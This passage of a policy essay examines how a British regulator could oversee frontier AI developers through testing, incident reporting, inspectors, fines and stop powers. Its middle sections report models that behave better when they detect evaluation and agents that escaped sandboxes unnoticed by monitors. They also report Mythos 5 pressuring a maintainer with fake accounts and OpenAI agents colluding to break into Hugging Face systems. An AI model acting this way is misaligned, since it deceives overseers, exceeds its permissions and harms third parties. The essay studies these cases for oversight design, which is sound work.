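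Developers and outside evaluators can disagree about whether a model has crossed a warning threshold, even when both have studied the matter closely. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access to a private version of a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A regulator would need the authority to settle such disagreements.

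A safety case goes further than a framework because it concerns a particular system. The developer might claim that a model will not help a novice to make a weapon, and support this with tests of the model, tests of its filters and a plan for suspending abusive accounts. The regulator can check each step and ask what would follow if one were wrong. British industry has long used safety cases, and some have failed. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A developer keen to release a model could easily make the same assumption.

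An information notice lets officials request the information behind these documents. In its public report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the real figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but a regulator deciding how soon to look again would want to read the private version.

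To use a notice effectively, officials still have to know what to ask for, and the developer must have kept the records. The law would therefore need to require developers to keep certain records, such as full test results and logs of what their agents did, and set a penalty for withholding them.

### Testing a model that suspects a test

Access before release lets the regulator test a model itself rather than rely on the developer's claims. Its staff can try to make the model write malware, deceive a user or get around a restriction, as AISI does when developers consent. Their conclusions depend heavily on the type of access they have. Black-box access means sending the model requests and reading its replies, as a customer would. White-box access also lets testers examine the model's internal activity and change how it works. If the duty were only to "provide access", a developer could hand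 over an ordinary account and claim to have complied.

Such tests are good at finding what a model can do, since a model that breaks into a well-defended test network clearly has the ability. It is harder to find out what a model will do, because it may behave better when it detects signs that it is being tested.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) draws on the institute's pre-release testing. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, one test examined alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. In 96% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

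The 96% figure means that Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested, not that it believed this, acted on it, or misbehaves when unobserved. A model that always suspected a test might even behave well in real use too. The danger comes from a model that can tell tests from real use and acts on the difference.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on o3, an older OpenAI model. When researchers removed the passages in which the model reasoned about being in a test, its rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a newer experiment, which added one line to a task saying it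 was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The same line barely changed the behaviour of its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Peralice did the work in a couple of days on a single task and calls it very tentative.

Even so, the numbers help show how a regulator could be misled. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 34% of real tasks but 7% of tasks it recognises as tests, and the regulator runs 20 separate tests. If the model took shortcuts at the real-task rate, the chance of seeing none would be about one in 4,000, so 20 clean results would look like excellent evidence. At the test rate, the chance would be about one in four, so the regulator might confidently approve the model on very little evidence.

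If a model may have detected that it is being tested, the clean results a developer needs to show before release are weaker evidence of how it will behave in normal use. Bad results are still informative, because a model that breaks the rules is worrying whether or not it detected the test.

White-box access can recover part of what is lost, because testers can suppress the internal signals associated with suspicion and see whether behaviour changes. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have this ability wherever the developer's own staff do, along with access to unedited reasoning, the right to retrain the model, and versions with fewer safeguards. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in better access, but the o3 experiment would have been impossible without it.

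Developers do not always publish the results a regulator would need. Anthropic's document on Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model's suspicion that it was being tested appeared to shape one of its choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the document offers little on whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A regulator could require developers to report the direction and size of this effect, and could reject a safety case that left them out.

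Testing also carries risks. In July 2026, during AISI's cyber tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it, according to AISI's analysis of the incident (2026). No real-world harm followed. AISI then stopped its most dangerous cyber tests while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It could resume most testing only around the start of October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). If a law had made release depend on AISI's results, developers would have faced delays.

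### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. Rules that apply only on release would not cover the model while it wrote the company's code and ran its experiments. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes how Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting an earlier Mythos model work widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use, because a short review could not reproduce long tasks on a real network. The institute concludes that control should rely more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

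The regulator would need to know which internal models a company is using, what they have permission to do, and what the company's monitors have caught. A monitor is usually another AI model that reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and raises an alarm if it spots a problem. A log with no alarms could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed something.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing, monitoring and investigating AI systems might become harder. AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected.

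In one experiment, AISI asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it tried in the weakest sandbox, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, against less than 15% for earlier models. Its undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. A real company should do better, because AISI had the company's safeguards switched off and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. But models are also getting better at solving hard problems without writing down their reasoning. A regulator that receives only the alarms would therefore have an increasingly incomplete record, and should also ask for tests of the monitors.

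### What an incident report would have revealed in July 2026

The regulator needs to hear quickly when monitoring fails. A useful test case for how quickly is the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The agents were taking part in a cyber security evaluation and were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them.

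According to the account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI dates a related event to 19 July, when five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers. For illustration, the clock starts on that day, as if staff had discovered the whole affair then. The right-hand column is an informed guess at what they could have established by each date.

| Deadline | Report due | What the regulator would probably have learned |
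|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20 July | Agents had left a test and entered another company's systems; whether they were still active; whom OpenAI had warned |
| 72 hours | 22 July | Which models and safeguards were involved; a first estimate of the scale; whether OpenAI had kept the logs |
| 15 days | 3 August | A fuller sequence of events, the company's own explanation and the changes it proposed |

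METR published its findings on 26 August, 38 days after the starting point, so no single deadline can provide both a prompt warning and a reliable explanation. A report after 24 hours helps the victim and lets the regulator warn others who run similar tests. Such a warning could have been valuable in a month when AISI's own tests went wrong. A report after 15 days is late for a warning and still early for a reliable explanation. New York chose 72 hours and California 15 days, but a British regulator could ask for a short notice within one day, more detail within three days and an analysis once it is ready. The regulator should expect mistakes in the first notice and not punish developers for honest ones.

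The reporting deadline starts only if somebody notices the incident. California's definition of an incident also depends in several places on death or injury, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not need a report. For this kind of event, it would be better to require a report whenever an agent acts on systems outside its permitted environment, whether or not it does damage.

That would cover near misses as well. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test that a faulty set-up had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, and triggered a security alert. The model did no damage and leaked nothing, but another laboratory with the same weakness would want to know about it. But a duty to report every odd action inside a sandbox would overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports.

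The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, promised to examine how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill's regime is mainly meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. If only the operators of these services had to report, officials would hear from the victims of an AI attack but not necessarily from the developer whose agents carried it out. It would be better to require reports from both, because each can expose gaps in the other.

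Fear of lawsuits will make developers cautious about what they write. California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Britain's air accident investigators deal with a similar problem by keeping the investigation of causes separate from blame. An AI regulator that also imposes fines would find this harder, and might need a separate investigation team. That team would need access to the model and its records, so the duty to preserve evidence should begin at once.

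### Whistleblowers

An employee may know that managers ignored a test result, or that nobody told the regulator about an incident. By reporting this, the employee can help officials decide which document to demand and whom to question. The report is usually only a lead, since the employee may have seen only part of what happened or be in dispute with the company.

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 already protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, including dangers to health and safety. Ministers could add the regulator to the official list of bodies that can receive such reports. But a worker may find it hard to show that a failed laboratory test endangers anyone. A clear legal duty on developers would help, because workers could report a breach of it without having to show danger. Most people who build frontier models work outside Britain, where the Act offers them little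 protection. A secret project may also involve so few people that managers can guess who made the report.

### Inspectors in the building

Resident inspectors could attend meetings, read internal discussions and ask an engineer what a chart means. They could notice a problem that nobody had thought to put in a report. Until autumn 2026, there was little experience of anything like this at AI developers. There is now some, but only with inspectors from private organisations.

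On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR access like that of its own employees. EconoTimes reports that six METR staff have desks and equipment at the company, and that their access is similar to that of its internal risk teams. This arrangement is much stronger than the one for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review's publication, though it did not remove anything. It can no longer veto METR's findings, but it can still require METR to remove sensitive material in predefined categories, and it decides what falls within them.

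The effect of that right became clear on 5 November. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the material could help other developers move faster, is a serious one. METR could at least describe what was missing, but readers still have to trust its judgement.

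OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to act as embedded assessors. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, too many social ties to the industry, and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The first two criticisms would also apply to a public regulator, since it would recruit from the same small pool of experts, and inspectors who shared an office with a developer's staff for a year would tend to befriend them. Rotating inspectors and barring them from holding shares in the companies would help somewhat.

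Parliament could address the complaint about authority by giving inspectors statutory powers, so that a developer could not end an inspection or narrow its scope when the questions became awkward. Redaction would also matter less, because a regulator could read a trade secret, keep it confidential and still act on it, whereas METR's influence comes largely from what it publishes. The regulator would have to protect this information, however, and attackers already target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

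Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Ministers may find the proposal helpful, but a company that expects to be inspected should not be the main author of the inspection terms.

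## How could the regulator make a developer comply?

An inspector with statutory powers still needs a way to respond when a developer withholds a document or releases a model against advice. The best British guide is the Online Safety Act 2023, because Ofcom has used it against large technology companies since March 2025. According to *Online Safety and Digital Regulation in Action*, by the law firm Trethowans, Ofcom can demand information, order a company to change its practices, and impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of global revenue, whichever is greater. With a court's approval, it can also cut a service off from British users. Ofcom cannot veto a new product, so Parliament would have to base that power on another law, such as health and safety law.

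The table shows the powers an AI regulator could have if Parliament drew on both. The speeds are estimates. In a judicial review, a court asks whether officials acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, while in a full appeal a tribunal can reconsider the decision itself.

| Measure | What the regulator would have to show | Speed | How the company could challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information notice | That it needs the material for its work | Days to weeks | Judicial review |
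| Compulsory outside review | A possible breach, or a risk of one | One to three months | Judicial review |
| Improvement order | Good reason to think the company is breaking a specific duty | Weeks | Full appeal, which suspends the order |
| Fine | A breach, on the balance of probabilities | Five months to well over a year | Appeal to a tribunal |
| Delay of release | Inadequate safety evidence, or a crossed threshold | Days | Urgent full appeal; the order stays in force |
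| Suspension of training or internal use | Reasonable grounds to expect serious harm if it waits | Hours to days | Urgent full appeal; the order stays in force |
| Withdrawal of a service | A serious risk that a narrower order would not remove | Days | Urgent full appeal; the order stays in force |
| Blocking of access | A continuing breach, proved to a court | Weeks to months | Opposition in court, then appeal |
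| Personal liability for managers | A crime, beyond reasonable doubt | A year or more | Criminal trial and appeal |

### Information and outside review

Ofcom can demand any information it needs to do its online safety work, or to decide whether to do it, so it does not have to suspect a breach first. In February 2026 it sent information notices to Meta, TikTok and X, asking, for example, how many posts they had removed and how many users had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the notices in the High Court, where X said the request would cost it millions of pounds. The court dismissed the case on 30 October and rejected the argument that the notices were disproportionate, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026).

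A developer would probably argue that the regulator was using a general power to gather information to get round the limits on a narrower one. Companies made this argument against Ofcom in a case described in Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026). The Act's rules on transparency reports, which companies must publish, cover less than Ofcom had asked for. The court agreed that a public body may not use one power to get round the limits on another, but found that these two have different purposes, because one makes companies publish information and the other lets Ofcom gather it for its own use. An AI law would probably also combine published safety frameworks with private demands for test results. Parliament could prevent a repeat of the argument by stating that one does not limit the other.

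Ofcom still took eight months to win, which is a long time in the life of a frontier model. A judicial review does not automatically suspend a notice, but a company can ask the court to suspend it.

The penalty for ignoring a notice also has to be large enough to make developers comply. Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin* (2025) records a fine of £20,000 on the message board 4chan for ignoring two requests, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. That comes to £26,000 at most, which a large developer might pay to keep an embarrassing test result private.

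If the regulator can't tell whether to believe a developer's documents, it could order an outside expert to investigate at the developer's expense. The Online Safety Act calls this a skilled person's report, an idea borrowed from financial regulation. The expert could be an evaluator like METR or Apollo Research, which already does much of this work by invitation. But it would report to the regulator, and the developer could not redact the evidence first. The regulator should choose the expert, or at least approve the choice, because an evaluator that hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to be lenient.

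### Orders and fines

An improvement order states what a company must fix and by when. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an inspector who believes that a business is breaking the law can issue one with a deadline at least 21 days away. If the business appeals, the order is suspended until the tribunal decides. An AI regulator could use a similar order to make a developer repair a faulty monitor or start keeping the logs that the law requires.

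Ofcom cannot act as quickly. It can require a company to take particular steps, but normally only after it has investigated, issued a provisional decision and considered the company's reply. In *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter of 6 October to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety suggested a new power to require interim action in urgent cases. Giving an AI regulator this power from the start would make sense.

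A warning is often enough to make a company comply. Ofcom concluded that Snapchat's risk assessment did not accurately represent the risks, and that Ofcom had grounds for enforcement. It gave the company a final chance to fix the problems instead of immediately opening a formal investigation, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Sets Out Enforcement Approach as UK Online Safety Regime Takes Hold*. An AI regulator could treat a weak safety case the same way, provided that the developer expected a penalty for doing nothing.

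Ofcom has to establish that a company probably broke a safety duty before it can fine the company. The company can appeal to the Upper Tribunal, which applies the principles of judicial review. In a full appeal, the tribunal would have to weigh the technical evidence itself. This would give developers more protection against officials who misread the science, but would take longer.

Fines also need clear rules. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026), by a lawyer who has long criticised the Act, argues that companies must be able to predict with reasonable certainty what they have to do to comply. This is a problem for the flexible, principles-based regulator that Ritchie and colleagues propose. A duty to "take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe" could keep up with new science, but a developer fined for breaching it could fairly object that the duty didn't specify which tests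 to run.

Ofcom deals with this by writing detailed codes of practice, which takes a long time. The first duties took effect almost 17 months after the Act became law. Smith thinks delay was always likely, given how many documents Ofcom had to write and consult on. An AI law could avoid some of this delay by putting the simple duties, such as registering, keeping logs and reporting incidents, in the Act itself. The regulator could enforce these at once while it worked on a code for the harder question of what counts as adequate testing.

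### Ofcom's record

Ofcom investigated more than 100 platforms in the first 18 months. By 6 October 2026 it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total, according to Griffiths. Only two had paid, and their combined £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. Most of the early cases concerned small foreign companies, and Griffiths expects larger firms with British assets to pay more readily.

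Some of the simpler cases moved fairly quickly. Sites with pornography have had to check users' ages since July 2025, and Ofcom opened investigations into dozens of them within days. Before the end of the year it fined AVS Group, which runs 18 such sites, £1 million, plus £50,000 for not answering information requests (NE Herald, *UK's Ofcom imposes first £1mn Online Safety Act fine*). A case against another adult site, Fapello, took nearly eight months, from its opening on 19 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications opened investigation into Fapello's compliance with age assurance obligations*) to a fine reported on 9 July 2026 (McGrady, 2026, *Ofcom Fines Operator of Fapello.com £630,000 for AV 'Failings'*).

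Proving that a developer's tests for biological weapons were inadequate would be much harder than proving that a website doesn't check ages, which anyone can see by visiting it. Ofcom's investigation of X over Grok's sexualised images is a closer comparison, and Ofcom was still publishing updates on it nine months after it began. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that it did not know what Grok had done until it investigated, according to the transcript in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). He also described a court case that week in which two Ofcom lawyers faced 50 from Meta, TikTok and X.

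A provider may change its behaviour even if it doesn't pay its fine. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000, including £30,000 for ignoring an information request, and announced that the site had brought in age checks. But in November, according to the uncorrected transcript of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the committee's chair cited Ofcom research that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties began. The record suggests that Ofcom can get small companies to make simple, visible changes, but it offers little evidence on whether fines could make a rich developer reconsider a release.

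### Ten per cent or $1 million?

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $400 billion for 2025. A fine of 10% of that revenue would be about $40 billion. A fixed cap of $1 million, which New York sets for a first violation, equals about 80 seconds of Alphabet's revenue.

Suppose Google could earn an extra $200 million in profit by skipping some required tests and releasing a model a month early. With the $1 million cap, it would come out $199 million ahead even if it were certain to pay the fine. With a $40 billion fine, skipping the tests would lose money on average if the chance of paying were more than one in 200.

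But 10% is the maximum, and regulators rarely impose it. If Google expected a fine of 0.1% of revenue, or $400 million, the early release would still be profitable unless the chance of a fine was above 50%. Ofcom's fines so far average less than £250,000, so developers have little reason yet to expect a fine as large as $400 million.

The definition of revenue matters too. Most of Alphabet's money comes from advertising, and the company would no doubt argue that a fine over Gemini should be based only on what Gemini earns. Meta is already contesting a similar question in court. In October it argued that Ofcom had wrongly given itself the power to impose penalties of an "unprecedented level of magnitude", according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*. The court had not ruled by the end of that month.

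A fine capped at a percentage of revenue is a weak deterrent for a laboratory that has billions from investors but almost no sales. If its revenue is $50 million, a 10 per cent cap limits the fine to $5 million. The Online Safety Act's alternative maximum of £18 million helps, but not much if releasing a model early would bring in another billion of investment.

Of the two fines, only the percentage is likely to change a release decision by itself, and only if the company believes the regulator would impose a large part of it. The $1 million fine could still have some effect, because the finding of a breach might worry customers and help people who want to sue. Neither fine would do much to stop a company that believes it is about to overtake all its rivals, or to undo the harm if the model turned out to be dangerous.

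### Stopping a model before harm

In October 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of its Instagram Instants product before launching it (Ofcom, 2026). Meta was required to assess those risks before the launch, but Ofcom was acting after it. A stop power, meaning legal authority to delay, suspend or forbid the training, internal use or release of a model, would let an AI regulator act before a launch.

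The main objection is that officials could halt a lawful product before anyone has shown it does harm. The regulator can repay a mistaken fine with interest, but a developer that loses three months to a mistaken order may never regain its lead. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public would blame them for a disaster they allowed but would hardly notice the benefits of a model they delayed.

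British law already allows something similar in workplaces. A health and safety inspector who believes an activity carries a risk of serious personal injury can issue a prohibition notice, even if nobody has been injured and the business has broken no law. The notice can take effect immediately and stays in force during an appeal unless the tribunal decides otherwise.

Such a notice can be reasonable and still wrong, as happened in the North Sea in 2013, when inspectors found corroded stairways on a Chevron installation and prohibited their use. Chevron sent the metal ashore for testing, which showed that there had been no risk of serious injury. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that a tribunal could consider this later evidence and cancel the notice. The same rule would suit AI, because a developer could clear its model with new tests instead of showing that the officials had been unreasonable.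 But a model's danger isn't visible like rust, and officials would often have to infer it from tests that the model may have recognised as tests.

Mistakes would be common even with good tests. Suppose the regulator examines 20 models a year and one is dangerous. If its tests flag 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, it will flag an average of 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones each year. About two thirds of its stop orders would then be for safe models. Preventing a catastrophe could justify these mistakes, but only if the regulator could correct them quickly.

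Defenders of the power would limit it by setting the thresholds in advance. ControlAI proposes a board that would define them and could order a model shut down. Some of the group's own prohibitions show how hard thresholds are to write. One would bar AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, which would seem to forbid much of the work Anthropic already does with its models. Another would bar systems from surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, and a developer could argue for months about what that means.

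A narrower threshold might forbid the internal use of a model that escapes a specified sandbox unnoticed in more than 1% of attempts. In the AISI experiment described earlier, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in about 16% of runs, but AISI had the company's safeguards switched off. Anthropic could reasonably object to a stop order based on that figure, so the threshold would have to specify the safeguards as well as the percentage. Thresholds this precise would give developers fair warning but would not cover unforeseen dangers. The regulator would need a reserve power for those, with a stricter test, such as reasonable grounds to expect serious harm before it could finish an investigation.

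A time limit on orders would reduce the harm from mistaken ones. An order might last 14 days, and a tribunal would have to approve any extension. After the break-in at Hugging Face, METR took more than five weeks to publish its findings, so a regulator would sometimes need an extension. Without a time limit, officials could keep an order in force indefinitely by putting off a decision about the model.

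The appeal has to be quick too. If it took eight months, as the case over Ofcom's information notices did, a developer could win after its model was already out of date. Suspending the order during the appeal would be worse, since the developer could release the model before the hearing. Parliament could instead require a hearing within a week, before a judge sitting with technical experts, and leave the order in force until then.

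The regulator's burden of proof should also depend on what it wants to stop. Delaying a release is the simplest example. Parliament could make release conditional on an adequate safety case, so that the developer has to supply the evidence. Parliament should also set a deadline for the regulator's answer, after which the release could go ahead. Otherwise, safe models would have to wait whenever the regulator's own testing broke down, as AISI's did in the summer of 2026.

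ControlAI would go further and require a licence before a developer starts a large training run, with a plan for shutting the system down if the risk became unacceptable. A developer can usually pause training, save its progress and resume later, but the pause may be expensive. If a run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for two weeks would cost about $67 million. Putting the chips to other work would reduce the loss, but it would also make it harder for the regulator to check that the run had stopped, because a busy data centre looks much the same whichever model it is training.

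An order to suspend internal use is the hardest to justify, because the company holds nearly all the evidence. It may also be the most urgent, if agents are already getting out of their permitted environment. The regulator might first order the company to cut the agents' internet access, which would leave most of its research unaffected.

### After release

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it in minutes, but a bank or hospital that has built on it may need weeks to replace it. The regulator should therefore have to consider narrower orders first, such as restoring the previous version, switching off a dangerous function or restricting it to approved customers. If it does order a full withdrawal, it should give deployers as much notice as is safe.

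If the developer refused to comply, the regulator could try to block access. Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers stop dealing with a service, or to make internet providers and app stores restrict access to it. Griffiths explains that Ofcom has to show a continuing breach or, for an interim order, that a breach is likely and the risk is too serious to wait for the full investigation. In practice, an interim order takes nearly as much evidence. He suggests that suspicion of a breach should be enough when the matter is urgent and the potential harm serious, but says that going through the courts would still not be particularly quick.

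An order to block a model would have to cover cloud companies as well as the chatbot's website, because many British products use the model through a cloud company. The order would also punish British customers for the developer's conduct, which is a good reason to leave the decision to a court.

These orders would do little about an open-weight model that is already public. The regulator could make the developer take down its own copy and warn users, and could stop British companies from hosting the model, but it could not remove the copies on private machines, so it would have to use the stop power before publication. It could let the developer offer the model through its own servers for a few months first, so that problems come to light while the developer can still withdraw the model. Users who want an open-weight model for privacy or independence would have to wait.

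### Senior managers

Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for its answer to an information notice. If the company commits an offence by ignoring the notice or giving false information, the manager may also be guilty of a crime unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent the company's offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

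Making managers personally liable can work where fines fail, because a company cannot go to prison in a manager's place. But if managers could go to prison for misjudging a scientific question, they might avoid asking for tests whose results could later incriminate them. It would be better to limit criminal liability to conduct that managers can clearly recognise as wrong, such as lying to the regulator, destroying logs or defying a stop order. The regulator would also need someone it could prosecute, so Parliament could make each developer name a manager in Britain, though that manager may have little say over a release that executives in San Francisco decide on.

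## Could a UK regulator enforce rules on developers based abroad?

Parliament can pass laws that apply to companies in San Francisco or Hangzhou, and it has done so several times. Enforcing these laws is harder because British inspectors and bailiffs have no authority abroad. A regulator needs the developer to have a connection with Britain that brings it under the law. It also needs leverage, meaning something in Britain that the developer would mind losing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that most frontier developers have their main laboratories outside the UK's jurisdiction. However, many of these firms have customers in Britain, and some have offices there.

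### Four hooks

The broadest basis for regulating foreign developers is that they offer a service in the UK. The Online Safety Act covers a foreign service if it has a significant number of British users, targets them, or poses a material risk of significant harm to them. An AI law could similarly cover any developer that sells access to its model to British customers, directly or through a cloud company. Developers would have a reason to comply because a court could block the service, cutting off their income from those customers.

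That leverage is limited. Suppose a developer has worldwide revenue of £50 billion, of which £2 billion (4%) comes from Britain. A fine of 10% of worldwide revenue would be £5 billion, or two and a half years of British sales. If the company had no assets in Britain, it could leave and refuse to pay, so the most the regulator could take away is its British business. Losing that would still cost the company far more than handing over some test results.

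Parliament would also have to define carefully what connection to the UK brings a foreign developer under the rules. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet, £7.5 million. Clearview argued that British data protection law did not cover its work for foreign police and government agencies. One tribunal agreed with Clearview, and a higher tribunal sided with the ICO only in October 2025.

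A regulator could enforce its rules more easily against a developer with a British office or laboratory, because it could inspect the premises, question staff and seize assets. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek doesn't appear to have a British office. A British subsidiary is usually a separate company from its American parent, so Parliament would need to make each liable for the other's breaches, as the Online Safety Act allows in some cases. Developers could still move their staff elsewhere, and ministers who want those jobs in Britain may be reluctant to provoke them.

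The third hook is supplying essential services. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticised a clause that ministers added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October. Under the clause, a developer anywhere could count as a "critical supplier" if, say, a British energy company used its model. The regulator can also put pressure on the energy company, which cannot leave the country. But taking away a model could make an essential service less safe. Smith gives the example of a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, which OpenAI's tools helped find that week.

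Government contracts are the only way to bind a foreign developer that needs no new law. A department can write into a contract that the developer must allow tests before each release, report incidents and accept the jurisdiction of the English courts. A developer that breaks these terms can lose the contract and perhaps future ones. However, the terms bind only companies that want the government's business, and a department that has built its services around one model will hesitate to cancel.

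### What happened when Ofcom pursued 4chan

Ofcom treats 4chan, an American message board, as covered by the Online Safety Act because it has British users. 4chan ignored Ofcom's information requests and has not paid its fines. It told a US court that it has no presence, infrastructure or operations outside the United States. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*, when Ofcom renewed its demand for a £520,000 fine, 4chan's lawyer again replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster.

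4chan had also sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington in August 2025. The court dismissed the case, but parts of its opinion were encouraging for 4chan. The lawyer Preston Byrne, who campaigns against the Act, quotes it at length in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026). The court said that Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US constitution. It cited a 1995 case in which an American court refused to enforce a British judgment that conflicted with the right to free speech. It added that American courts need not enforce foreign penalties even when no constitutional right is at stake. These remarks were not necessary to decide the case, so they do not bind other courts, but they suggest that Ofcom could have difficulty enforcing its penalties in the United States.

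An AI regulator might avoid the first problem. An order to make a chatbot refuse certain questions could raise a free speech issue, but a demand for the logs of an agent that broke into a hospital's computers looks more like ordinary safety regulation. The second problem would remain, because any fine would still be a penalty.

Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs on 20 October 2026 that if foreign courts obstructed it, Ofcom would eventually have to accept that it could not recover the fines. Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, quotes a summary of her evidence by the political website Guido Fawkes. Four of the fined sites had blocked British visitors, and three were still running unchanged.

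Griffiths had explained the difficulty in his letter to peers two weeks earlier. If a company has British assets, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send in bailiffs. If it has none, Ofcom often has to work with foreign police and private specialists to find people and property to pursue, and some companies have deliberately incorporated where public registers reveal little. Ofcom also cannot ask a court to block a site solely for not paying if the site has since complied or shut out British users. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider allowing such requests.

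Outright defiance seems to be rare, however. Preston Byrne says Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and only four, all his clients, have refused. Some of the others may have blocked British visitors or kept quiet, but so low a count is striking because Byrne opposes Ofcom.

American politicians have backed companies that refuse to comply. Two bills before Congress in October 2026, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would let Americans sue foreign agencies that try to censor them, by removing the immunity that normally protects foreign states in US courts. If either passed, an AI regulator that tried to control what a chatbot tells its users could be sued there.

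Google and OpenAI have far more to lose in Britain than 4chan does, so 4chan's behaviour is a poor guide to theirs. Meta, TikTok and X fought Ofcom's demands for data in the High Court in London rather than ignoring them or leaving the country.

Withdrawing a dangerous model from Britain also protects British people less than blocking a pornography site does. When a pornography site blocks British visitors, most British children can no longer reach it, which achieves much of what Ofcom wanted. But after a developer withdraws a model, a criminal in another country can still use it to attack a British hospital, and the hospital can no longer use it for defence.

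### Would Britain lose the best models?

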